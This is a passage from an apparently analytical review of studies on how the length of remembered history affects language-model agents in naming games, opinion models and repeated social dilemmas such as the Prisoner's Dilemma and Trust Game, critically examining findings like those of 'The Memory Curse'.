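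Mehdizadeh and Hilbert attribute the penalty to conflicting memories, which last longer in a longer window. This is plausible, but a bridge between two conventions would do badly with any memory length. If two of its neighbours always use M and the third always uses P, its best choice is M, which still fails in a third of its games. Longer memory may hurt bridges mainly because it lets more conventions survive, so more agents have neighbours who disagree. Identifying partners in the prompt would help separate these explanations, since a bridge could then use M with some neighbours and P with others.

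### Would other models behave in the same way?

To check whether the results were specific to Gemini, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave two other models the same histories Gemini had for 240 decisions in rounds 100 to 200, when most groups were still divided. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%.

This is good evidence that the models respond to short histories in similar ways, but it does not show that groups of Claude or GPT agents would end up with the same number of conventions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not rerun the simulations with these models, and small differences between individual decisions can add up over hundreds of rounds. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, individual agents from four models had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT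 and Llama agents settled on "his".

Larger simulations also show that a sparse network doesn't necessarily lead to lasting division. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on different networks, using the follow-up study's choice tables for Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each agent had five memories and a choice of two words. For 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the agents reached agreement in every run on every network. Agreement took up to twelve times as long when each agent had only four neighbours as when everybody could meet everybody.

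These networks were random, so an agent's neighbours were seldom neighbours of each other, and there were few tight clusters where a local letter could persist. With two words to choose from instead of ten, the agents also had fewer ways to divide. The results are therefore compatible with Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's, but they suggest that clusters matter more than having few connections.

Passaro and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping the same neighbours. When the program reshuffled all the connections before every interaction, groups typically reached agreement 14% faster, presumably because small clusters could no longer settle on their own convention and keep it. Large Llama groups choosing between "young" and "old" were an exception. They always agreed when each agent kept the same four neighbours, but never when the program reshuffled those neighbours or when everyone could meet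 everyone. A stable neighbourhood can therefore delay a common convention or make it possible, depending on how the model responds to mixed histories. All these simulations used the same memory length, so they cannot show whether a longer or shorter memory would change the pattern.

### Writing the convention down

An agent that sees only a window of recent rounds has to work out the convention again before every choice. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to let agents write down what they have learned. Two agents running on GPT-5.4-mini had to invent a code for eight objects, such as a small red circle. In each of 200 rounds, the sender saw four objects and described one of them with a short string of symbols, and the receiver had to guess which one. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

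All agents saw their last 20 rounds. Some also kept a notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote in full after every round, while others kept a ten-slot list and could change one slot at a time. With 27 possible messages, accuracy over the last 50 rounds was 66% with the 20-round window alone, 65% with the notebook and 53% with the list. Talebirad and colleagues attribute the list's lower accuracy to the old and conflicting entries that accumulated in it. Each average comes from only three runs, but the problem resembles the inertia in the naming game, where obsolete choices also keep influencing the agent.

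The notebook had a clear advantage when the code was harder to track. With 64 possible messages, pairs with only a window scored 50%, 34%, 52% and 52% when the window covered 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, so showing the agents more of the raw history barely helped. Pairs with a notebook and a 10-round window reached 94%. The notebook is a short summary memory that the agent rewrites in full each time, so the agent can remove a wrong guess about the code. These results come from pairs, though, and in a population a notebook might also make it easier for separate clusters to keep separate codes.

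### How quickly past interactions lose influence

Fictitious play with ten memories gives the latest interaction the same weight as the oldest, 10% each. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, measured these weights directly in a different task. He gave DeepSeek a controlled history of other people's attitudes and recorded how the model changed its own. He then fitted

change in attitude ≈ Σ_*k* *K*(*k*) × (*p_k* − *a*)

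where *a* is the agent's present attitude, *p_k* is the attitude it met *k* interactions ago, and *K*(*k*) is the influence of that interaction. The set of weights is called a memory kernel. The current interaction had a weight of 0.27, so on its own it moved the agent about a quarter of the way towards the other person. All the earlier interactions together had 47% as much weight as the current one. Most of this came from the first few, and the influence of older ones vanished.

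The current interaction therefore accounted for about two thirds of the total weight (1/1.47). An agent that weighted its naming-game memories like this would probably abandon M after three recent P's, even with seven M's still in the prompt. Extending its memory from five interactions to ten would make little difference. But the same extension lowered the success rate of Gemini agents on decentralised networks from 91.5% to 85.2%, so they probably gave old interactions more weight than DeepSeek did.

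The difference could come from the model or the task. An attitude can shift slightly after each conversation, while an agent in the naming game has to choose one letter and may simply count the letters it remembers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's logs contain hundreds of thousands of choices, which should be enough to estimate a kernel for the naming game. Until then, the DeepSeek measurement is a reason to doubt that memory length affects every model in the same way, but it should not be used as a general rate of forgetting.

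### When slow change is useful

Inertia is a disadvantage when agents need to abandon a local habit, but it can help when everyone might otherwise drift towards an extreme. Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart (2026), in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse*, simulated the second case with 100 people discussing two topics on a social network. The simulation used equations rather than language models, with each person represented by a set of numbers, so the result concerns memory in a mathematical model of opinion.

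Each simulated person remembers, by default, the last 25 opinions they expressed and the last 50 they encountered. They sort the people they remember into an in-group with similar opinions and an out-group with different ones. When they post, they may try out a slightly changed opinion, and they are more likely to adopt it if it increases

*U* = (1 − *λ*_self) × [(1 − *λ*_pull) × *d*_out − *λ*_pull × *d*_in] − *λ*_self × *d*_self

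*d*_out, *d*_in and *d*_self are the average distances from the remembered opinions of the out-group, the in-group and the person themselves. The two *λ*s set how strongly people want to be consistent and to resemble their in-group. People therefore want to stay close to their in-group and their own past opinions, and far from their out-group. A further penalty applies to opinions outside the range the platform accepts.

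In some simulations the population split and a substantial number of opinions moved well outside the accepted range, which Klingborg and colleagues call runaway polarisation. This tended to be less common when people remembered more of their own posts or more of other people's. Klingborg and colleagues explain that a longer record keeps people closer to what they said before and gives them a steadier picture of the groups around them.

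The anchoring works much like the inertia in the naming game. Suppose somebody shifts to a more extreme opinion and keeps posting it. If they remember five posts on the topic, the new opinion is the majority after three, and the wish to be consistent then gives them a reason to keep it. If they remember 25, the new opinion takes 13 posts to become the majority, and until then the same wish pulls them back towards their old opinion.

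It is uncertain whether language-model agents would benefit in the same way. A term in the equation makes the simulated people favour consistency, but an agent with 25 of its old posts in the prompt might defend them, exaggerate them or copy somebody else's. Isabella in Smallville had a complete record of her past and still took on the interests of the agents she talked to.

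## Repeated social dilemmas with 0 to 80 remembered rounds

An outdated memory can keep agents from agreeing in the naming game. In a social dilemma, remembering a defection also gives an agent a reason to retaliate, and retaliation adds another defection to both players' records. The first experiments with language models tested how the models react to a defection in short games and did not vary memory length much.

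### One defection in ten rounds

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play ten-round games with the complete history in the prompt. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 10 and the other player earned 0.

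One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against it, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. Changing the labels, the cover story or the length of the game made little difference. But when GPT-4 played another copy of itself, both cooperated in all ten rounds. GPT-4 could therefore look perfectly cooperative or completely unforgiving, depending on whether its history contained a single defection.

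GPT-4 earned 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 points by continuing to defect, compared with the 0 + 9 × 8 = 72 it would have earned by forgiving the program at once. The program earned 10 points, but would have earned 82 if GPT-4 had done so. Akata and colleagues note that constant defection is also the equilibrium of a game with a known end. This probably isn't why GPT-4 kept defecting, because its play didn't change in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round. It started cooperating again when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

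### How much history Llama 2 could use

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, ran 100-round games with Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5. They chose how many past rounds to show the models by testing them against a program that always defects. Nothing can make this opponent cooperate, so a model that interprets the history correctly should soon defect and keep defecting.

Against an opponent that never cooperated, Llama 2 stopped cooperating after 5 to 10 rounds, whether its prompt included the full history or only the last ten rounds. With the ten-round window, it then defected until the end. With the full history, its cooperation soon rose again, and it cooperated constantly after round 50. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 leans towards positive-sounding options and has trouble extracting useful information from long prompts. Window size made no difference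 to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5, so the researchers used ten rounds for all three models.

When it remembered ten rounds, Llama 2, an older model, reacted sensibly to a partner that would not cooperate. Longer memory made it more cooperative, but only because it stopped responding to what had happened in the game, so more cooperation is not always a better response.

With the memory window fixed at ten rounds, the three models faced opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. Llama 2 mostly cooperated when its opponent cooperated in at least roughly two thirds of the rounds. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its opponent never defected. Occasional defections reduced cooperation far more in Llama 3 than in Llama 2, even though both models had the same amount of history.

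In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) shortened the history in the middle of a game. Four OpenAI and Google models played 20 rounds against a program that always defects, and late in the game some of them could see only the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation fell by 4.4 percentage points with three rounds visible and 7.0 with seven, compared with 5.4 with the full history. This is weak evidence about forgetting, because the program defected in the hidden rounds just as it did in the visible ones.

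### Seven models, four games and 500 rounds

*The Memory Curse* varied memory length much more widely and tested seven open models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-4-Scout-17B, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. In each game, two or three copies of one model played each other and saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The history listed every player's move and the agent's own payoff. Each model played four games, with three runs per game at each memory length, for 756 runs in total.

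The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its total long-run payoff and to reason briefly before choosing. They also told it that another round would follow with a probability of 99%, up to a maximum of 500 rounds. If games had ended at that rate, they would have lasted 100 rounds on average, and fewer than one in a hundred would have reached the maximum. But the paper reports about 378,000 reasoning texts, which equals 756 × 500, so the games seem to have run for the full 500 rounds. An 80-round window would therefore have been full for most of each game.

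The four games follow the versions in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to support cooperation. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as Ma and colleagues' experiment with students, multiplied by 100. A point in the next round was worth 0.99 points now. Lasting cooperation under those payoffs requires a value of only 0.5, so the incentives strongly favoured cooperation between players who could remember a defection.

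In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, plus 2 points for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Against a claim of 5, a claim of 4 earns 6 points, so each player is tempted to go just below the other, and repeating this reasoning leads both to claim 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

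In the Public Goods Game, each of three players has one point and can keep it or put it into a common pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally. They get 1.5 points each if everyone contributes and 1 point each if nobody does. A contributor gets back only half of its own point, so a player always earns more points in a single round by keeping it.

In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, both get 10 points. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

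### From no memory to eighty rounds

The table gives the seven models' average cooperation rate in each game and the model whose rate fell the most between two and eighty remembered rounds.

| Game | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds | Largest fall from 2 to 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 43% | 98% | 88% | 87% | GPT-OSS-20B, 92.1% to 20.6% |
| Public Goods Game | 14% | 78% | 63% | 51% | GPT-OSS-120B, 75.4% to 4.0% |
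| Traveler's Dilemma | 31% | 74% | 59% | 39% | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 88.9% to 8.0% |
| Trust Game | 4% | 58% | 40% | 23% | GPT-OSS-120B, 92.7% to 7.3% |

Without memory, cooperation was below 50% in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In 26 of the 28, cooperation peaked with a memory of five rounds or fewer. The decline after that could reduce payoffs substantially. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% with two remembered rounds to 9.5% with eighty, and its average payoff fell from 8.59 points per round to 5.19.

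Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost all the time in three of the games whenever it remembered at least one round, but in the Trust Game its cooperation rate fell from 50.8% with two remembered rounds to 6.9% with eighty. GPT-OSS-120B never defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma once it had any memory, yet it had the largest fall in cooperation in both the Public Goods Game and the Trust Game. Most studies use the Prisoner's Dilemma, but these results suggest that a model's behaviour in that game is of little use for predicting how it will use its memory in other dilemmas.

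Cooperation sometimes declined even with a short history. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 84.9% of its decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma with three remembered rounds and 36.2% with five, though the prompts differed by only two short lines. Cooperation also changed abruptly between one remembered round and two. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rose from zero to 74% in the Public Goods Game, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 100% to 50.8% in the Trust Game. The paper's main graphs start at two rounds, so they don't show these changes.

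Some of the rise in cooperation from zero memory may come from telling agents that they have a memory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 2.7% of decisions with no memory and in all of them with a memory of one round. Remembered moves cannot explain the difference in the first round, when even the agent with memory had nothing to remember. The wording of the prompt might, because it includes the number of past rounds the agent can see. The published prompt also includes a statement that the other player will be able to see the present choice in later rounds, which would be false in games where nobody had any memory.

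### What the count of 18 out of 28 includes

The main result of *The Memory Curse* is that longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. The paper calls these "memory cursed" and describes their decline as severe and steady. It calls the other ten "memory immune", which it defines as keeping cooperation at 95% or more at every memory length.

The published rates do not quite fit either description. Nine of the ten immune combinations were below 95% with no memory. Llama-4-Scout is listed as immune in the Traveler's Dilemma, but it cooperated in only 0.4% of decisions with a memory of one round. The rule can therefore apply only to memories of two or more rounds. Even then, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B falls below 95% in the Trust Game, with 94.1% at three rounds, 92.0% at five and 90.2% at ten. Applying the rule strictly from two rounds would give nine immune combinations and 19 others.

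The cursed group includes every case that did not stay near full cooperation, however small the decline. Cooperation was lower with 80 remembered rounds than with two in all 18 cases, but Mistral-7B's rate in the Trust Game fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%, with a rise to 40.2% in between. The model was fairly uncooperative in that game at every memory length, and memory had little effect. Mistral-7B also lost fewer than 12 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma.

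When memory increased from two to eighty rounds, cooperation fell by more than 20 points in 15 of the 28 combinations. It did not rise by as much as one point in any of them. The lack of gains is less informative than the declines, because the combinations that did not decline were already close to 100% and had almost no room to improve.

The definition of cooperation also makes one of the largest drops look worse than it was. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate in the Traveler's Dilemma fell by 81 percentage points, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. With eighty remembered rounds, the two agents mostly claimed 4 points instead of 5. They had stopped cooperating by the paper's definition but still avoided most of the undercutting that pushes claims toward the minimum. Llama-4-Scout with one remembered round is an even clearer example, since its cooperation rate was 0.4%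 but its agents earned 4 points per round.

The decline was usually uneven, and only six of the 18 series fell from two rounds to eighty without rising at some point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell from 92.8% at two rounds to 78.4% at five, rose to 100% at ten, and fell to 12.6% at eighty. Llama-3.3-70B in the Trust Game cooperated more with twenty rounds (45.7%) than with ten (32.8%). These results do not identify the best memory length for a particular agent, although they suggest that very long histories should generally be avoided.

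### How much the runs differed

The standard deviation across runs shows how consistently agents behave, which the average cooperation rate does not. In the Public Goods Game, Llama-4-Scout behaved consistently when it remembered two rounds, with an average cooperation rate of 82.6% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across the three runs. When it remembered eighty rounds, the average was 45.8% and the standard deviation was 24.0 points.

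GPT-OSS-120B is a more extreme example. In the Traveler's Dilemma with forty remembered rounds, its cooperation rate averaged 34.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6. Since a rate must lie between 0 and 100%, these figures are possible only if the agents cooperated almost all the time in one run and hardly ever in the other two, so the average is not close to the rate in any run. The agents were very consistent within each run, but nobody could have predicted whether they would cooperate.

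*The Memory Curse* attributes the wider spread to chance events early in a game, whose effects persist when agents remember many rounds. That explanation fits these cases, but the standard deviation was larger at eighty rounds than at two in only ten of the 18 cursed combinations. In the other eight it was smaller, so longer memory made those agents more consistent as well as less cooperative. For Gemma-3-12B in the Trust Game, it fell from 3.1 to 0.9 points as cooperation collapsed. When every run ends in near-constant defection, the runs differ little from one another.

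Three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. For GPT-OSS-20B in the Public Goods Game with eighty rounds, the main results give a cooperation rate of 5.2% with a standard deviation of 0.4. The paper reports the same condition again as a baseline for another experiment, where the rate is 21.2% with a standard deviation of 22.3. Cooperation was low in both cases, but the rate is much less certain than the main results suggest.

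### Copies that never see a defection

Every agent in the main experiment played copies of itself with the same memory length. This limits the evidence from the immune combinations. If two copies cooperate from the first round, their record contains only cooperation, so remembering eighty rounds instead of two gives them no earlier defection to respond to. Five of the seven models cooperated in this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so most of the results for that game cannot show how those models would treat a partner who had defected.

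By the same measure, GPT-4 would have looked immune in Akata and colleagues' games because it cooperated in every round with a copy of itself, but it never forgave the program that defected once. A better test would insert one accidental defection into each game, say in round 20, and compare how long agents with different memory lengths take to return to cooperation.

Mixed groups could also behave differently from groups of copies of the same model. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in every combination and found that the cooperation supported by repeated play drops sharply when an agent's partners vary. In *The Memory Curse*, agents always had the same partners and could not leave one who treated them badly, although agents in a later spatial version of the dilemma could.

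The experiment shows that longer memory can be harmful even under favourable conditions. The players were identical, the payoffs rewarded lasting cooperation and the next round was nearly certain. To investigate why the same models did worse with more history, the researchers changed what the remembered rounds contained and how the agents reasoned about them.

### Newer models in shorter games

None of the seven models was among the strongest available in 2026. Two studies of newer models suggest which results might carry over, although neither used close to 80 remembered rounds.

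Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. As well as watching the models play, they asked each model what it would do next after each possible outcome of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. All five models always cooperated if both players had cooperated in the previous round. If only the partner had defected, Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o never did.

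The models were then given a description of the last two rounds. If both players had cooperated in the latest round, four of the models cooperated regardless of what had happened in the round before. Claude defected if its partner had exploited it in that earlier round. It would have cooperated if it had remembered only the latest round, so the extra round of memory changed its choice. This is a small effect in a hypothetical situation, but it isolates the influence of one additional remembered defection better than the 500-round games do.

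The same five models also played each other for ten rounds with the full history in the prompt. When they knew only that the game would last at least ten rounds, every pair cooperated throughout. When they knew it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. As with the immune combinations, no model had a chance to respond to a defection, so these games did not test forgiveness.

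Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that cooperation varied far more among 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models played ten-round dilemmas with full history against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and constant defection. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The more varied opponents probably explain part of the difference from the almost perfect cooperation that Pal and colleagues found, since a sensible agent should not keep cooperating with a constant defector.

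Newer versions of a model were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3, while among OpenAI's smaller models it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Some of the cooperation also depended on how close the game was to its end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of its decisions up to the ninth round and in none in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time at the end. Affonso did not vary memory length, so it is unclear from these figures whether a long record would reduce Claude's cooperation. Baseline cooperation rates differ so much between models that the curves for seven open models are a poor basis for guessing how memory length would affect Claude.

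## Why longer histories lowered cooperation

Suppose two agents, Rosa and Emil, have cooperated for 99 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In round 100 Emil defects by mistake, and in round 101 Rosa retaliates once. Then both go back to cooperating. If their prompts include the last two rounds, the mistake appears in rounds 101 and 102, the retaliation appears in rounds 102 and 103, and from round 104 they see only cooperation. If their prompts include the last eighty, the mistake stays through round 180 and the retaliation through round 181. If either defection provokes another, that one also stays for eighty rounds.

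To illustrate the effect of a longer history, suppose each defection in the prompt raises the chance of another in the next round by a hypothetical 2 percentage points. With a two-round window, a defection leads to 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 more on average before it leaves the window, so defections die out. With an eighty-round window, it leads to 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 more, so defections multiply until they fill the record.

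This assumes that each defection counts as much in a long record as in a short one. If Rosa responded to the proportion of bad rounds, as in the calculations by Glynatsi and colleagues, each defection would count a fortieth as much in the eighty-round window as in the short one. It would still provoke 0.04 further defections on average, and memory length would make no difference.

*The Memory Curse* proposes that its agents fell into a spiral in which an occasional defection triggered retaliation, the retaliation stayed in the prompt, and the growing record made further defection the most likely continuation. This could happen because an agent takes the record as evidence that its partner can't be trusted, or because the model simply continues the pattern in the prompt.

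The agents' written reasoning contains examples that seem to fit each explanation. In the Trust Game with two remembered rounds, Gemma-3-12B went back to cooperating in round 3 to break a run of defections. With eighty remembered rounds, it noted in round 256 that its partner always defected and decided to keep defecting too. GPT-OSS-20B's entire reasoning in round 500 of a Public Goods Game was a copy of the previous round's result. These are selected examples, but the researchers also ran several experiments to find the cause.

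### Replacing the record with invented cooperation

An eighty-round prompt differs from a two-round prompt in both length and content. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers kept the Trust Game history at eighty rounds and replaced all but the most recent ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points. The table gives the cooperation rates of the five models they tested, with the ordinary two-round window for comparison.

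| History in the prompt | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real rounds | 9.5% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 34.8% |
| 40 invented, 40 real | 10.6% | 13.5% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 28.5% |
| 70 invented, 10 real | 46.0% | 26.4% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| 78 invented, 2 real | 84.0% | 36.3% | 97.4% | 87.9% | 45.4% |
| 2 real rounds only | 51.2% | 28.7% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 37.8% |

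Every model cooperated more when its history contained 78 invented rounds than when it contained 80 real ones. The prompts were equally long, so the content of the history must affect cooperation.

Every model also cooperated more than it did with the plain two-round window, even though it saw the same number of real rounds. The invented rounds therefore did more than remove earlier defections from the history. They showed a partner that had cooperated dozens of times in a row, a good reason to trust it, and they showed the agent itself cooperating, which gave the model a pattern to continue. The effect also reinforced itself, because both players saw a false record, and if they cooperated as a result, their real rounds became cooperative too.

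The experiment shows that prompt length can't be the whole explanation. *The Memory Curse* concludes that it also rules out any effect of length, but a long prompt might still reduce cooperation somewhat, with the 78 rounds of perfect cooperation outweighing that effect. Replacing those rounds with neutral text of the same length, such as a description of the weather, would be a better test.

The invented rounds were always the oldest in the history. When half the record was invented, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated only slightly more than they did when the whole record was real. They may have given recent rounds more weight, or forty real rounds may have contained enough defections to start the spiral of defection. Putting the invented rounds at the end of the history would help to distinguish these explanations.

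A second version of the experiment used the Traveler's Dilemma and compared two kinds of false record. One contained only claims of 5, the cooperative choice. The other used the mix of claims that agents had really made, with each 3 lowered to 2 and each 4 raised to 5. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the cooperative record and 3.1% after the mixed one. The figures for Mistral-7B were 52.4% and 28.8%.

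This is stronger evidence about content, since both records were false and equally long. However, the other three models still cooperated at least 94% of the time after the mixed record. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated that often in this game whenever they remembered at least two rounds, but Gemma-3-12B's rate rose from 35.3% with a real record to 94.5% with the mixed one. The recoding may have contributed to this rise, because it turned every claim of 4, which counts as a defection, into full cooperation.

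Monoli and colleagues deleted defections from the record without inventing anything to replace them. This made almost no difference in their games against a constant defector, where cooperation fell by 5.1 percentage points with the deletions and 5.4 without them. They suggest that agents kept retaliating because of what they themselves had written. Some agents wrote a reflection every round, and these reflections stayed in their prompts after the deletion. Cooperation fell by 9.3 points among these agents, compared with 0.8 points among agents that wrote none.

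That explanation is plausible and could account for the different result in *The Memory Curse*, where the history contained moves and payoffs but none of the agents' earlier reasoning. But the changes are too small to rely on. Some of Monoli and colleagues' agents had no history in their prompts, so there was nothing to delete, yet their cooperation fell by 6.0 points in the same condition.

### Pairing short memories with long ones

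The researchers paired an agent that remembered two rounds with a copy that remembered eighty to test whether remembering more made an individual agent less cooperative. In the Trust Game, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less in all five pairs.

| Model | Both remember 2 | Both remember 80 | Mixed pair: agent with 2 | Mixed pair: agent with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 38.0% | 17.7% |
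| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.2% | 2.0% | 32.3% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 40.7% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 6.1% | 32.2% | 12.9% |

Both agents in a pair played the same game, and the one with the longer memory had the more cooperative partner, so it can't have defected more just because its partner treated it worse. This makes the comparison more informative than one between separate games, which may have gone differently for many reasons. However, the short-memory agent was always Player 1, and *The Memory Curse* describes the two roles in the Trust Game as having different payoffs. Swapping the roles would help show whether the payoffs contributed to the difference.

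The cooperation rates don't show why agents with long memories cooperated less, because two different motives would produce the same gap. The agents may have held grudges, as the paper's term "grudge-holders" suggests. Or, after seeing a partner return to cooperation repeatedly over eighty rounds, they may have concluded that they could defect without losing that cooperation.

The results were less uniform in the Public Goods Game, which has no separate roles. The table shows how often groups of three contributed as the number of members with long memories increased.

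| Model | None remember 80 | One remembers 80 | Two remember 80 | All remember 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.5% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 28.2% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 82.6% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The paper describes distrust as contagious, so that even one agent with a long memory makes the others cooperate less. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B fit that description. But Llama-4-Scout cooperated more in mixed groups than in either kind of uniform group, and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost all the time in every group.

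The lone short-memory agent in a GPT-OSS-20B group contributed in 37.7% of rounds, while its two partners contributed in 5.0%. *The Memory Curse* treats this as a useful kind of forgiveness, but forgetting made the agent easier to exploit as well as more cooperative. Each agent gets 1 point per round if nobody contributes. All three received the same share of the pool, but the short-memory agent gave up its own point more often, so it earned about 0.33 points less per round than each partner.

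### Less cooperative language, not more suspicion

If long histories made agents suspicious, their reasoning should have become more suspicious too. To check, the researchers counted defensive words, such as "risk", "betray" and "punish", and cooperative words, such as "trust", "mutual" and "fair", in more than 378,000 reasoning texts.

| Model | Defensive words per 1,000, with 2 and 80 rounds | Cooperative words per 1,000, with 2 and 80 rounds |
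|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.2 → 10.7 | 42.0 → 37.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 11.5 → 12.3 | 30.4 → 28.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.5 → 16.9 | 23.8 → 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9 → 9.4 | 16.8 → 10.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.4 → 12.9 | 35.6 → 15.3 |

Defensive language hardly changed, becoming slightly rarer in four of the five models. Cooperative language declined in all five, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. The agents seem to have written less about what they could gain together, without writing more about betrayal.

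This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. An agent that has settled into defection has less reason to write about trust, whatever led it to defect. The lists are also crude. "Mutual" counts as cooperative even in "mutual defection", while "defect" counts as defensive even when an agent is only reporting what happened. (A later experiment with mobile agents measured the sentiment of whole reasoning texts instead.)

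The researchers used another pair of lists to count forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", and history-focused terms. With eighty remembered rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the combined count in the ten combinations of model and game that they class as immune to long memory, and 34% in the eighteen in which cooperation declined.

Part of this difference comes from the lists themselves. The forward-looking list includes the beginnings of "maintain cooperation" and "continue cooperating", which naturally turn up more often when agents are cooperating. "Consistently" counts as history-focused, even when an agent is noting that its partner has consistently cooperated.

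With eighty remembered rounds, some models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, referred to defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning texts but still cooperated at high rates. They detected the defections, or at least the possibility of them, but did not treat them as a reason to retaliate.

### Choosing without written reasoning

The main experiment required the models to write out their reasoning, but the researchers also ran all the games with an instruction to output only the action. For each model, the table shows the game in which written reasoning lowered cooperation most when the model remembered eighty rounds.

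| Model | Game | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trust Game | 100.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Traveler's Dilemma | 85.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Traveler's Dilemma | 100.0% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Public Goods Game | 100.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Public Goods Game | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Trust Game | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Public Goods Game | 9.0% | 4.0% |

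The table shows only the largest drop for each model, so it exaggerates the overall effect. With eighty rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the same in 7 and lower in 4. Where it was lower, the difference could be large. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53.0% of the time when it reasoned and never when it didn't.

Written reasoning also made cooperation more likely to fall as memory grew. When memory increased from two rounds to eighty, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points in 15 of the 28 combinations with reasoning and in 8 without it. Some of the declines without reasoning were still large. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the Trust Game, for example, fell from 90.6% to 1.6%. The two GPT-OSS models account for six of the eight declines without reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI trained them to reason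 before answering and they kept doing so even when told to output only the action.

*The Memory Curse* suggests that agents used their reasoning to list past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify. Reasoning may also have produced the first defection. An agent that works through the payoffs may notice the temptation to defect and do so once, and a long memory then retains that defection. An agent that answers without reasoning may cooperate from the start and keep repeating the move that fills its record. Inserting the same accidental defection into games with and without reasoning would help separate these explanations.

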